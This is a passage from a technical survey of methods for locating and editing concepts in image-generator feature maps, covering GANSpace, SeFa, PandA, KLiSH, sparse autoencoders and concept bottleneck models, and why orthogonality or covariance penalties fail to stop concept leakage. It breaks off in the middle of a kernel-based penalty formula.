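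The writing direction for a concept also can't be found just by subtracting two averages. A position labelled "tree" can't also be labelled "car", so the difference between the average features at tree positions and at all others partly reflects the absence of cars. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this by using only positions where the concept is present and estimating how the features change as the concept's score rises. On artificial data with known writing directions, this method recovered the directions almost perfectly, while the same calculation on all positions was less reliable.

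### When concept directions are perpendicular

Simple projection would be enough if each concept had a single direction for both reading and writing, perpendicular to the directions of all other concepts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) derive conditions under which something like this must hold. They train linear classifiers for several yes-or-no concepts in the usual way, on only some combinations of those concepts. If the classifiers are right about every combination, including unseen ones, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on, then the features must be a sum of separate vectors, one for each concept. The change that switches one concept on must also be perpendicular to the change for any other concept. In this ideal case, each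 concept's reading direction is parallel to its writing direction, so projecting out one concept leaves the others unchanged.

Real networks only approximate this. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of models that turn images into feature vectors. The average cosine between the directions of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Sums of separate concept vectors explained only 40 to 60% of the measured variation, which means much of the variation depended on how the concepts combined.

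There is less reason to expect perpendicular concept directions in a GAN generator. The theorem applies to features used by linear classifiers, whereas a generator's later layers are nonlinear and trained only to produce convincing images. In Progressive GAN, the cosines between the directions for age, gender and eyeglasses are about 0.5, far from zero, but these directions are in its latent space, and its feature maps could differ.

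## Finding parts and appearances without labels

Labels restrict a search to concepts that someone chose in advance. Dissection had no label for the letterbox unit, for example. Without labels, researchers look for structure in the feature maps and then work out what it means.

### Directions of largest variation

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along each. In GANSpace, Härkönen and colleagues applied it to BigGAN. They drew random inputs $z_j$ and recorded the feature map $r_j$ that each one produced at an early layer, flattened into one long vector. If $\mu$ is the average of these vectors and the columns of $V$ are the principal directions, the coordinates of feature map $j$ are $c_j = V^\top(r_j - \mu)$. A linear regression then gives the latent direction $u_k$ that goes with component $k$:

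$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \lVert u\,c_{jk} - z_j \rVert^2, \qquad z' = z + \alpha u_k$$

PCA splits the feature map $r$ into $\mu + VV^\top(r-\mu)$ and a remainder. But the edit replaces $z$ with $z'$, so it can change every number in $r$. For StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues applied PCA to the vectors $w$ instead of the feature maps, because this gave better controls.

In every model tested, only the first 20 or so components changed layout and viewpoint. In a cat generator, fixing the first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and changed the cat's appearance. Fixing eight random directions instead and randomising the rest changed almost everything.

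Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, introduced SeFa, which needs no samples at all. The first layer of a conventional generator computes $y = Az + b$, so moving $z$ by $\alpha n$ changes $y$ by $\alpha An$, whatever $z$ was. SeFa looks for the directions of length 1 that make this change largest:

$$n^* = \arg\max_{n^\top n = 1} \lVert An \rVert^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues, and computing them takes less than a second per model. In StyleGAN, $A$ is the map from $w$ to a layer's style settings, and one can stack the maps of several layers.

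GANSpace and SeFa should give the same directions on BigGAN's first linear layer, the one Härkönen and colleagues used, apart from sampling error and the normalisation that SeFa usually applies to $A$. The components of BigGAN's $z$ are independent and have equal variance, so the covariance of the features after a linear layer is proportional to $AA^\top$, and the regression in GANSpace returns the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, up to their length. The methods differ in StyleGAN, where GANSpace analyses the latent vectors and SeFa analyses the weights, as *OptGAN* (2022) points out.

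Neither method labels the directions it finds. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface with sliders that let users try each component on a range of layers and label it. Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators to judge the top 50 directions for five generators. In the two lowest layers, the annotators counted only 9 to 15 directions with an obvious effect, and about as many with a meaningful effect.

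A direction that people can name may still mix concepts. In GANSpace, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, plausibly because marketing photographs show sports cars there. Turning a dog often opened its mouth. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that GANSpace edits were highly entangled in some cases. They got better results with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates, whereas the PCA used in GANSpace only makes them uncorrelated.

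GANSpace and SeFa can also miss a concept that changes too little of the image. In a Progressive GAN trained on faces, Shen and Zhou found no direction for eyeglasses. The closest was their gender direction, which raised a classifier's gender score by 0.55 and its age score by 0.46, but its eyeglasses score by only 0.09. The direction that InterFaceGAN learned from labels raised the eyeglasses score by 0.24, though it also raised the gender score by 0.37. Adding glasses alters a small part of a face, so a search for the largest change is unlikely to favour it.

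### Grouping channels by the region they affect

Besserve and colleagues looked for groups of channels, and measured what each channel does by intervening on it. They take two independent inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and copy a set of units $U$ from the second feature map into the first. Averaging the size of the resulting change over many pairs gives an influence map, which has one value per pixel:

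$$\text{IM}(U) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2} \left|\, f\big(r_U(z_2),\; r_{\overline{U}}(z_1)\big) - G(z_1) \,\right|$$

Without the absolute value, a channel that brightens some images and darkens others could seem to have no effect.

The method computes a map for each channel, averages it over the colours and smooths it. It then sets the strongest 25% of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. Stacking these maps gives a matrix $S$ with one row per channel and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates $S$ as $WH$, where neither factor has negative entries. The $K$ rows of $H$ are template regions, and $W$ holds the weight of each template in each channel's map. The method assigns each channel to the cluster of the template with the largest weight in its map. Users have to choose $K$.

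Besserve and colleagues proved that this procedure recovers the right groups in the toy network whose groups are exactly modular. The proof requires each group to affect some area of the image that no other group affects. This area might be the border of the image for the background and the centre for the object. Real channels often break this condition, and some of the measured maps spread over the regions of several clusters.

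The maps have two other weaknesses. The threshold gives every channel a region of the same size, so a channel that barely affects the image counts as much as one that changes it a lot. The maps also show where the image changes but not how, so a channel for hair colour and a channel for hair length could end up in the same cluster.

The clearest clusters came from a β-VAE rather than a GAN. A β-VAE is a type of variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress images into a short code and rebuild them. In one trained on faces, three clusters of channels matched the background, the face and the hair. To test the clusters' stability, Besserve and colleagues ran the clustering twice on overlapping subsets of the channels and compared the cluster assignments of the shared channels. Over 90% of the assignments agreed with three clusters, but agreement dropped considerably with four. Swapping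 the whole face cluster between two samples gave a hybrid with one person's facial features and the other's hair.

They repeated this with DCGAN, which has a similar architecture. Three clusters were again the most stable, but they matched concepts less well. One combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the image, including hair and background. A clustering can therefore be stable, meaning that the procedure reliably repeats it, even if its clusters don't correspond to anything people would name.

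In larger models, swapping one layer had little visible effect. BEGAN, a GAN that makes higher-resolution faces, needed swaps in layers 5 and 6 together. These gave one module for hair, one for the eye contours, mouth and nose, and one for the eyelids and face shape. Besserve and colleagues attribute the need for a second layer to the greater number of layers. BEGAN's skip connections, which carry features past a layer, may also play a role. Because the concept part spans two feature maps, splitting only one would miss some of it.

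The BEGAN hybrids looked almost as realistic as unmodified samples. Their FID from real photographs was 2% to 16% higher, depending on the module. FID compares whole collections of images, so it could miss a small number of badly broken hybrids.

BigGAN has 12 blocks of four convolutional layers, and swapping two successive layers within a block again worked better than swapping one. Hybrids of a rooster and an ostrich kept nearly the same bird and changed the background. One hybrid of a koala and a teddy bear had the teddy bear's texture and the koala's colour. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such combinations are possible but not how often a swap succeeds. Swapping feature maps also leaves the other inputs to BigGAN's later layers unchanged.

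### Separating where from what

Influence maps assign each channel to a region, but the same channel can generate skin on a face and sand on a beach. Other methods therefore treat position and channel as separate dimensions of the feature map.

*Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses separate sets of directions for the channels, height and width of the feature map. GANSpace is the special case that flattens the map and uses a single set. For an 8 × 8 map with 512 channels, the flattened vector has 32,768 entries, while the three sets have 512, 8 and 8 directions.

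In a Progressive GAN trained on faces, the channel directions mostly changed style, such as hair or skin colour. One height direction tilted the head up and down, and one width direction turned it sideways. Combining directions from all three sets changed the size of the forehead or the shape of the face. As in GANSpace, a regression maps each edit back to the latent space. The directions for hair colour, tilt and turn interfered with each other less than those of GANSpace and SeFa did. But the comparison covered only these three attributes, and people picked the directions by hand.

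Separate directions for height and width suit movements better than objects. Each pattern they produce is a column profile multiplied by a row profile, which can describe a rectangle but not the outline of a face. *PandA* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2022) solved this by merging height and width into a single list of positions. The name stands for "parts and appearances". A part is a region of the image, and an appearance is a direction in channel space, such as skin or sky.

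For image $i$, let $Z_i$ be the feature map written as a matrix with $C$ rows, one per channel, and one column for each of the $S$ positions. The model is

$$Z_i = A \Lambda_i P^\top$$

Each column $a_j$ of $A$ is an appearance, and each column $p_k$ of $P$ is a part, given as a weight for every position. All images share $A$ and $P$, but each has its own coefficients $\Lambda_i$. The entry $\lambda_{jk}$ is the amount of appearance $j$ in part $k$. For example, a large coefficient for "skin" in the "forehead" part means a bare forehead.

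To learn the factors, Oldfield and colleagues minimise the reconstruction error over many feature maps:

$$\min_{A, P}\; \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lVert Z_i - A(A^\top Z_i P)P^\top \rVert_F^2 \qquad \text{subject to } P \geq 0$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The coefficients are $\Lambda_i = A^\top Z_i P$, so they need no separate training. A good reconstruction pushes the columns of each factor towards length 1 and right angles, which makes them nearly orthonormal. For the parts, this has a useful consequence. Two columns without negative entries can be perpendicular only if no position has a positive weight in both, so the parts settle on separate regions. When Oldfield and colleagues dropped the constraint $P \geq 0$, the parts spread over the whole image.

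Optimising $A$ and $P$ jointly is difficult, so they take turns. With $\eta$ as the step size, each round consists of

$$P \leftarrow \max\{0,\; P - \eta\,\nabla_P \mathcal{L}\}, \qquad A \leftarrow A - \eta\,\nabla_A \mathcal{L}$$

The first step improves the parts and sets any negative weights to zero. The second improves the appearances, using the new parts. $P$ starts from small random values, while $A$ starts from the leading principal directions of the channel values. This puts the most common appearances in the first columns, where they are easy to find. The method still works if $A$ starts from random values, but the first columns are harder to interpret.

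The user chooses the number of parts. With few parts, one may cover a whole face, while with many there are separate parts for eyebrows and teeth. Using the same parts for every image relies on objects being in the same place each time, which is roughly true of aligned portraits but not of cars or animals. For these, an optional refinement keeps $A$ fixed and adjusts $P$ to a single image by minimising the same error. A hundred rounds took 127 milliseconds at one of the layers tested.

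To edit an image, one adds appearance $j$ to part $k$ and runs the remaining layers:

$$x' = f(Z_i + \alpha\, a_j\, p_k^\top)$$

With orthonormal factors, this raises $\lambda_{jk}$ by $\alpha$ and leaves all other coefficients unchanged. The user can also replace $p_k$ with a region drawn by hand. Oldfield and colleagues enlarged just one eye by using half of the "eyes" part. But an arbitrary region generally isn't a combination of the learned parts, so such an edit also changes numbers that the factors don't describe.

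The product $a_j^\top Z_i$ gives the strength of appearance $j$ at each position, and people name the appearances by looking at these maps. Oldfield and colleagues found a "background" appearance in all five generators they tested (Progressive GAN, BigGAN and the three versions of StyleGAN). Adding it where there is an object removes the object and fills the gap with scenery that suits the picture. In BigGAN's mountain scenes, they found separate appearances for the foreground, the middle distance and the background.

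The background appearance can also separate objects from their surroundings. On generated dogs, its masks had an average IoU of 0.65 with those of a separate segmentation model, against 0.48 for an earlier unsupervised method by Luke Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues. On human faces, the scores were 0.46 and 0.37. These results are good for a factor that nobody trained to find backgrounds, but the masks are still far from precise outlines.

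PandA trains quickly. Preparing its edits for a comparison on faces took 0.87 minutes, compared with 177 for the StyleSpace method and 324 and 348 for two methods that need a separate optimisation for each region. SeFa is faster, but its edits affect the whole image. PandA's edits were the most local of the six methods compared.

Removing a tree with a strictly local edit leaves its shadow behind, because the shadow lies outside the edited part. Oldfield and colleagues also found that editing feature maps causes artefacts more often than editing latent codes. This is probably because such edits can fall outside the generator's range.

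### What the factors leave out

PandA never reconstructs a feature map perfectly. The part it misses is

$$R = Z - A(A^\top Z P)P^\top$$

If the columns of $A$ and $P$ are exactly orthonormal, $A^\top R P = A^\top Z P - A^\top Z P = 0$, which means that $R$ is perpendicular to everything the factors can express. The energies, or sums of squared entries, then add up:

$$\lVert Z \rVert_F^2 = \lVert A^\top Z P \rVert_F^2 + \lVert R \rVert_F^2$$

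As an example, take a feature map with two channels and four positions. There is one appearance, and the two parts cover the first two positions and the last two:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 4 & 8 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^\top = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strength of the appearance at the four positions is $a^\top Z = (5, 7, 2, 2)$. The coefficients are therefore $12/\sqrt{2}$ for the first part and $4/\sqrt{2}$ for the second, and the reconstruction and its residual are

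$$a(a^\top Z P)P^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3.6 & 3.6 & 1.2 & 1.2 \\ 4.8 & 4.8 & 1.6 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & -2.6 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 3.2 & -0.6 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The feature map has an energy of 100, the reconstruction 80 and the residual 20. PandA's factors are only nearly orthonormal, so in a real layer the energies of the reconstruction and residual add up only approximately to that of the feature map. In one BigGAN layer, the entries of $A^\top A$ differed from those of the identity matrix by 0.0008 on average.

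$R$ is what the factors don't reconstruct, and the training objective contains no information about concepts, so the 20 doesn't measure how much of the feature map is unrelated to the concept. Suppose the first position shows bare ground and the second shows a tree. The reconstruction is (3.6, 4.8) at both, so the difference between them is entirely in the residual, which is (−0.6, −0.8) at the ground and (−2.6, 3.2) at the tree.

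More appearances wouldn't solve this. With a second appearance at right angles to the first, $AA^\top$ is the identity matrix and the residual becomes $Z(I - PP^\top)$. The energy of the reconstruction rises to 90, but the reconstruction is now (2, 6) at both of the first two positions, so the tree is still only in the residual. PandA with a full set of appearances likewise loses whatever varies within a part. On a 16 × 16 grid with 512 channels, eight parts give 4,096 coefficients to describe 131,072 numbers. A tree that fills a small corner of one part could easily disappear from the reconstruction.

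If someone decides that the first part with appearance $a$ represents a concept, the concept part is the single term $\lambda_{11}\,a\,p_1^\top$, not the whole reconstruction. This term has an energy of 72. The residual has an energy of 28, with 8 from the other part and 20 from the reconstruction error. The energy isn't enough to tell whether the term carries the concept, because the later layers may respond strongly to small numbers and ignore large ones.

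### Clustering the feature vectors

PandA assigns positions to parts that all images share. Clustering instead groups the feature vectors themselves, so a tree can be anywhere in the image. The standard algorithm, K-means, assigns each vector to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, showed why this fits GAN features poorly. Labelling each pixel by its nearest class centre, much as Xu and Zheng had done, worked far worse than using a linear classifier. Flat boundaries can therefore separate the classes, even though the classes don't form compact clusters around their centres.

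Their algorithm, KLiSH, uses those flat boundaries. It starts with many small K-means clusters, typically too many, and trains a linear classifier to separate each one from the rest. The cluster that its classifier recovers least accurately is the least likely to be a real class, so KLiSH merges it with the cluster whose classifier responds to the most similar set of pixels. It then retrains the classifiers and repeats. People decide when to stop merging and then name the remaining clusters, which can take less than a minute for a whole dataset.

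The scores below are mean IoUs in percent on generated faces. For the two methods without labels, Xu and colleagues matched the clusters to the classes as favourably as possible and kept the best of five runs.

| Generator | Linear classifier, with labels | Class centres, with labels | K-means | KLiSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 82.7 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 56.3 |
| StyleGAN | 73.8 | 46.6 | 38.5 | 45.7 |
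| Progressive GAN | 69.3 | 41.8 | 17.4 | 29.0 |

KLiSH beats K-means on every generator, but a few labels work better. Xu and colleagues also used the StyleGAN2 clusters to train a segmentation network, which they tested on real photographs. It scored 47.2, about the same as a network based on one labelled image (47.1) and well below one based on ten (58.5). The clusters gave an IoU of 82.2 for skin and 76.5 for hair, but zero for hats and earrings. Methods without labels tend to miss rare or small features, as SeFa did with eyeglasses.

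A cluster's classifier also supplies only a reading direction, so projecting it out carries the same risk of leakage as with labels.

### Sparse codes

A sparse autoencoder drops the assumption that there are fewer factors than channels. It rebuilds a vector from a much longer code in which most entries are zero. If $r_p$ is the vector of channel values at one position, the code $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat r_p$ are

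$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_e r_p + b_e), \qquad \hat r_p = W_d h + b_d$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\lVert r_p - \hat r_p \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert h \rVert_1$. The second term adds up the entries of $h$, and a larger $\beta$ forces more of them to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction, and multiplying it by its entry in $h$ gives a candidate concept part. A layer with 512 channels and a code eight times as long would have 4,096 directions. They can't all be perpendicular, so the energies of the individual terms no longer add up as they do for orthonormal factors.

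The closest work on image generators concerns diffusion models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) steered Stable Diffusion by changing sparse codes in its text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors. They didn't split the feature maps that produce the image, though other groups have applied sparse autoencoders to that part of the model.

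Olson and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the DINOv2 model. In layer 36 of its 40 layers, 90 of the 12,288 code entries were active for every class in some broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and for no other class. That is encouraging for a method without labels, but these entries made up less than 1% of the layer's code.

In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) took controls from a GAN because diffusion features don't come with an explicit set of factors. They changed StyleGAN2's style channels one at a time and grouped those with similar effects on the image. They used a vision-language model to select the meaningful groups, based on a series of edited images for each, though people could also do this by hand. Then they trained a network to reproduce a chosen channel's effect in the feature maps of a diffusion model.

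## Training a bottleneck with a concept code and a remainder code

In a concept bottleneck, someone lists the concepts before training and reserves a slot for each, whereas the entries of a sparse code have no names until someone inspects them. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottlenecks for classifiers in 2020. Their network first predicts concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A classifier can sometimes work with only the listed concepts, but an image generator also needs a remainder code for whatever the list leaves out, because no list covers everything in a face.

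### Building the slots into a new generator

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, trained generators from scratch with such a layer inside. For each of $k$ concepts, the layer computes two embeddings (short vectors) from the activations that reach it. One stands for the concept being present, $t_i^+$, and the other for it being absent, $t_i^-$. The layer also predicts the probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present, and mixes the two:

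$$t_i = \hat c_i\, t_i^+ + (1 - \hat c_i)\, t_i^-$$

One more embedding, $t_{k+1}$, holds the unknown concepts. Each embedding has $m$ numbers, so the code has $m(k+1)$ numbers, and the later layers receive only this code. To add a smile, one replaces $\hat c_i$ with 1 and runs the rest of the generator.

In a plain GAN, this code is the generator's input. In StyleGAN2, the layer worked best after the mapping network, so that every later layer receives the code.

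Training combines three losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$. The task loss is the usual one for the type of generator, and the concept loss compares each $\hat c_i$ with a label. The orthogonality loss is meant to stop the unknown embedding from becoming a disguised copy of the known ones. For each image, it averages the absolute cosine between the unknown embedding and each concept embedding:

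$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{\text{images}} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|\cos(t_i,\, t_{k+1})\right|$$

To measure control, Ismail and colleagues collected, for each concept, 1,000 generated images that a classifier judged to lack it. They then switched the concept on and measured steerability, the percentage of new images in which the classifier found the concept. They compared their model with two older designs that take the labels as an extra input, the conditional GAN and ACGAN.

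| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 5.4 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| ACGAN | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| GAN with bottleneck | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |

The bottleneck scores highest in every column, and its score barely drops when the list of concepts is longer. But it still fails about three-quarters of the time on average, and its success varies widely between concepts. Switching on "male" worked 53.7% of the time, while "mouth open" worked only 8.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for ACGAN. ACGAN also did better when five concepts were changed at once, succeeding 55% of the time against the bottleneck's 36%.

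The bottleneck cost almost nothing in image quality. On small face images, the FID of StyleGAN2 went from 9.0 to 9.1.

Ismail and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the bottleneck GAN.

| Version | Average steerability |
|---|---|
| Complete | 25.6% |
| Without the orthogonality loss | 19.9% |
| Without the unknown embedding | 16.5% |
| Without the concept loss | 11.0% |

The concept loss matters most, since without it nothing ties a slot to the concept it is named after. Dropping the unknown embedding also raised the FID to 44.1. Without this embedding, information about hair, background and lighting has to pass through the concept slots, which have room for it because $t_i^+$ and $t_i^-$ are whole vectors that the network computes for each image. People worry less about this kind of leakage, where other information ends up in the concept part, than about the reverse. The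 unknown embedding makes it less necessary but doesn't rule it out.

The larger drawback, for anyone who wants to understand an existing generator, is that this method builds a different one. We learn little about where an ordinary StyleGAN2 represents smiles by training another generator to represent them in a fixed slot of the concept code.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

Kulkarni and colleagues instead use a generator that is already trained. They place a concept bottleneck autoencoder, with encoder $e$ and decoder $d$, between the generator's frozen halves $h$ and $f$. As before, $u$ is the free remainder, $r' = d(c, u)$ is the rebuilt version of $r$, and $x' = f(r')$ is the image generated from $r'$, but $c$ now stands for all the named slots together.

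Each yes-or-no concept has two numbers called logits, one for "yes" and one for "no", and the difference between them determines the predicted probability. With eight concepts, the code consists of 16 logits and 40 free values.

To switch a concept, one swaps its two logits. If "smiling" has logits of 3.1 for yes and −0.4 for no, the swap lowers the probability of a smile from 97% to 3%. Swapping has the advantage of using only logits the encoder produced, but it changes the code least for faces the encoder was unsure about. If the logits are 0.1 and 0, the swap changes almost nothing.

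In the plain GAN and Progressive GAN, the code splits a spatial tensor $r$, which is a feature map in the usual sense. In StyleGAN2, $r$ is a latent vector, so the StyleGAN2 results are strictly about splitting the input to the later layers. In all three generators, the labels describe whole images, and a user can't choose where in the picture a concept appears.

Four losses train the encoder and decoder. The reconstruction loss makes the detour through the code harmless:

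$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert r' - r \rVert^2 + \lVert x' - x \rVert^2$$

The concept loss compares the logits with labels $y$ that an existing classifier $M$ assigns to the generated image. Writing CE for cross-entropy, which is large when the right label gets a low probability, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \text{CE}(c,\, y), \qquad y = M(x)$$

With these two losses alone, the decoder would see only codes that came straight from the encoder. It could draw the smile from $u$, ignore the "smiling" slot and still reconstruct every face. The two intervention losses are there to prevent this. During training, one concept is switched to give an edited code $\tilde c$ with target labels $\tilde y$. The decoder turns it into $\tilde r = d(\tilde c, u)$, and then

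$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int1}} = \text{CE}(M(f(\tilde r)),\, \tilde y), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{int2}} = \text{CE}(e_c(\tilde r),\, \tilde y)$$

where $e_c$ is the part of the encoder that outputs the logits. Under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int1}}$ the classifier has to find the new concept in the edited image, and under $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int2}}$ the encoder has to find it in the edited features. These losses train the first side of the test for a split directly, since changing the concept part should change the concept. No loss covers the second side, in which someone changes $u$ and checks that the concept stays.

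The method needs no real photographs, because the generator supplies the images and $M$ supplies the labels. It trains 4 to 15 times faster than a bottleneck model built from scratch. However, passing images through the autoencoder lowers their quality, raising the FID on StyleGAN2 faces from 7.66 to 9.52. Some loss is hard to avoid, because the autoencoder has to represent a vector of 512 numbers with only 56. FID doesn't measure how often the autoencoder returns a slightly different person.

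### What the labels contribute

The encoder learns what each concept slot means from the labels $M$ provides. If $M$ labels every wide mouth as a smile, the encoder learns to do the same, and it will still score high accuracy when tested against $M$. A bottleneck's concept accuracy therefore measures agreement with $M$, and is only as reliable as $M$'s labels. The first intervention loss also depends on $M$, so a weak classifier makes the bottleneck worse at both reading concepts and controlling them.

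Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels of two painting styles, Thomas Kinkade and Van Gogh, in the training data of a diffusion model with a bottleneck. The bottleneck learned the swapped labels, so switching on one style produced the other. When they trained models on random labels instead, concept accuracy never rose above chance. Concept accuracy can therefore expose random labels during training, but not a consistent labeling mistake.

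The number of labels seems to matter less than their quality. Labeling about 20% of the training images made the face GAN as steerable as labeling all of them.

### Editing the code or optimising the features

Kulkarni and colleagues have another way to switch a concept, which doesn't use the decoder. It starts from the original features $r$ and searches for a small change $\delta$ that makes the encoder report the target concept:

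$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{CE}(e_c(r + \delta),\, \tilde y) \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ kept small}, \qquad x' = f(r + \delta)$$

This needs only an encoder. They also train one without a decoder and call it a concept controller. Nothing sits between the two halves of the generator, so unedited images keep their original quality.

The search controls StyleGAN2 much better than the code does.

| Images | Steerability, editing the code | Steerability, optimising the features |
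|---|---|---|
| Faces | 40.27% | 61.66% |
| Birds | 10.52% | 65.11% |

On birds, edits made through the code fail nine times in ten, but a search guided by the same encoder succeeds, so the weak point is probably the decoder. The decoder has to rebuild a whole bird from a short code, and after an edit that code may be a combination of slots and remainder that the encoder never produces. The search avoids both problems because it keeps every detail in $r$ that the code would lose and changes only what the edit requires.

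But this success isn't evidence for the split, and neither was Xu and Zheng's success in guiding a search with their linear classifier. Editing the code holds $u$ fixed, while the search can also change the numbers from which the encoder computes $u$. The first step of the search follows the gradient of the encoder's concept score. If the encoder were linear, that gradient would be the same for every image, and the search would just move along the weights of a linear classifier. So the better figures come from a nonlinear version of a reading direction, not from a concept part.

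The decoder might still be useful for the change alone. Instead of running $d(\tilde c, u)$, one could run

$$r + d(\tilde c, u) - d(c, u)$$

which adds the effect of the edit to the original features and leaves the reconstruction error out. An edit of this kind would keep the role of $u$ and most of the detail. It would not help if the decoder barely responds to the slot.

### Does the search only fool the classifiers?

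The search method comes from research on adversarial attacks, where people look for tiny changes that make a classifier detect something absent from the image. Edits here are also evaluated with a classifier, so a high score could mean that the search has found changes that trigger classifiers without producing a smile.

There are some reasons to doubt this. A classic attack changes pixels freely, while $\delta$ has to act through the later layers of a generator, which mostly turn small changes in their input into ordinary changes to a face. The search also targets the encoder, which takes features as input, whereas an image classifier scores the finished picture. However, attacks often transfer between networks, and shared blind spots are more likely here because the encoder learned its concepts from a classifier's labels. Editing the code is also open to this problem, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int1}}$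 trains the decoder to satisfy $M$.

Human ratings are a better test of whether the edits visibly change the image or only fool a classifier. Kulkarni and colleagues ran a large user study and report that it supports both the concept predictions and the edits. However, the ratings covered only two concepts, both on faces. The largest gain from the search was on birds, from 10.52% to 65.11%, and the only evidence for that gain comes from a classifier.

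Another check is to look at where the image changes. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a bottleneck classifier on StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}+$ codes for skin photographs and chest X-rays. They moved the code along a concept's direction in steps of increasing size and mapped the pixels that changed. They kept the regions that changed at many step sizes, because large steps also alter correlated features and very small ones change too little to see. On such a map, a "smile" edit would look suspicious if its changes were faint and scattered over the whole picture. An edit confined to the right region may still change it in the wrong way.

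### Why orthogonal embeddings can still share information

If the remainder $u$ already reveals the smile, the decoder can ignore the "smiling" slot, and switching the slot may do nothing. Orthogonality losses are meant to prevent this by keeping the concept out of the remainder. Researchers have also applied the idea outside images. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses the same cosine loss, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the division into known and unknown parts to a language model with 8 billion parameters.

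The cosine loss constrains much less than its name suggests. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the "smiling" embedding is (1, 0) for a smile and (−1, 0) otherwise, and the unknown embedding is (0, 1) for a smile and (0, −1) otherwise. The two are perpendicular in every image, so the loss is exactly zero. Yet the unknown embedding reveals the smile every time. A right angle between two vectors within one image doesn't prevent them from varying together across images. (The residual of an orthogonal projection can leak in a similar way.)

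Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, replaced the cosine with a penalty on covariance. Their model edits gene-activity profiles of single cells, but its bottleneck has the same layout. Each concept is a single number instead of a vector, which leaves less room for other information in the concept part. Over a batch of cells, the penalty is the sum of the squared covariances between every concept and every number in the remainder:

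$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} = \big\lVert \widehat{\text{Cov}}(\hat c,\, u) \big\rVert_F^2$$

One practical reason for penalizing covariance was that a cosine needs two vectors of equal length, while a covariance can compare 8 concepts with a remainder of any size. The penalty also detects the dependence in the example above, where the second number of the unknown embedding rises and falls with the smile.

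Covariance detects only linear relations, though. Let $c$ take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let $u = c^2$.

| $c$ | $u = c^2$ | $c \cdot u$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The averages of $c$ and $c \cdot u$ are both 0, so their covariance term is $0 - 0 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$. But $c$ completely determines $u$, and knowing $u$ is enough to tell whether $c$ is zero. The covariance of $c$ and $c^2$ is zero for any $c$ distributed symmetrically about zero (with finite moments), because $\text{Cov}(c, c^2) = \mathbb{E}[c^3] - \mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]$ and both terms vanish.

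The spread of the remainder can encode a yes-or-no concept, just as the spread of a residual could encode trees even when the class means were equal. If $u$ is −1 or 1 at random when there is no smile, and −3 or 3 at random when there is one, its covariance with the concept is 0, but the nonlinear decoder can still tell the two cases apart.

### A penalty that detects nonlinear dependence

Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, published a stronger penalty in November 2026. It compares pairs of samples. For samples $a$ and $b$ in a batch of $n$, it computes how similar their concepts are and how similar their remainders are:

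$$K_{ab} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert c_a - c_b\rVert^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right), \qquad L_{ab} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_a - u_b\rVert^2}{2\sigma_u^2}\right)$$

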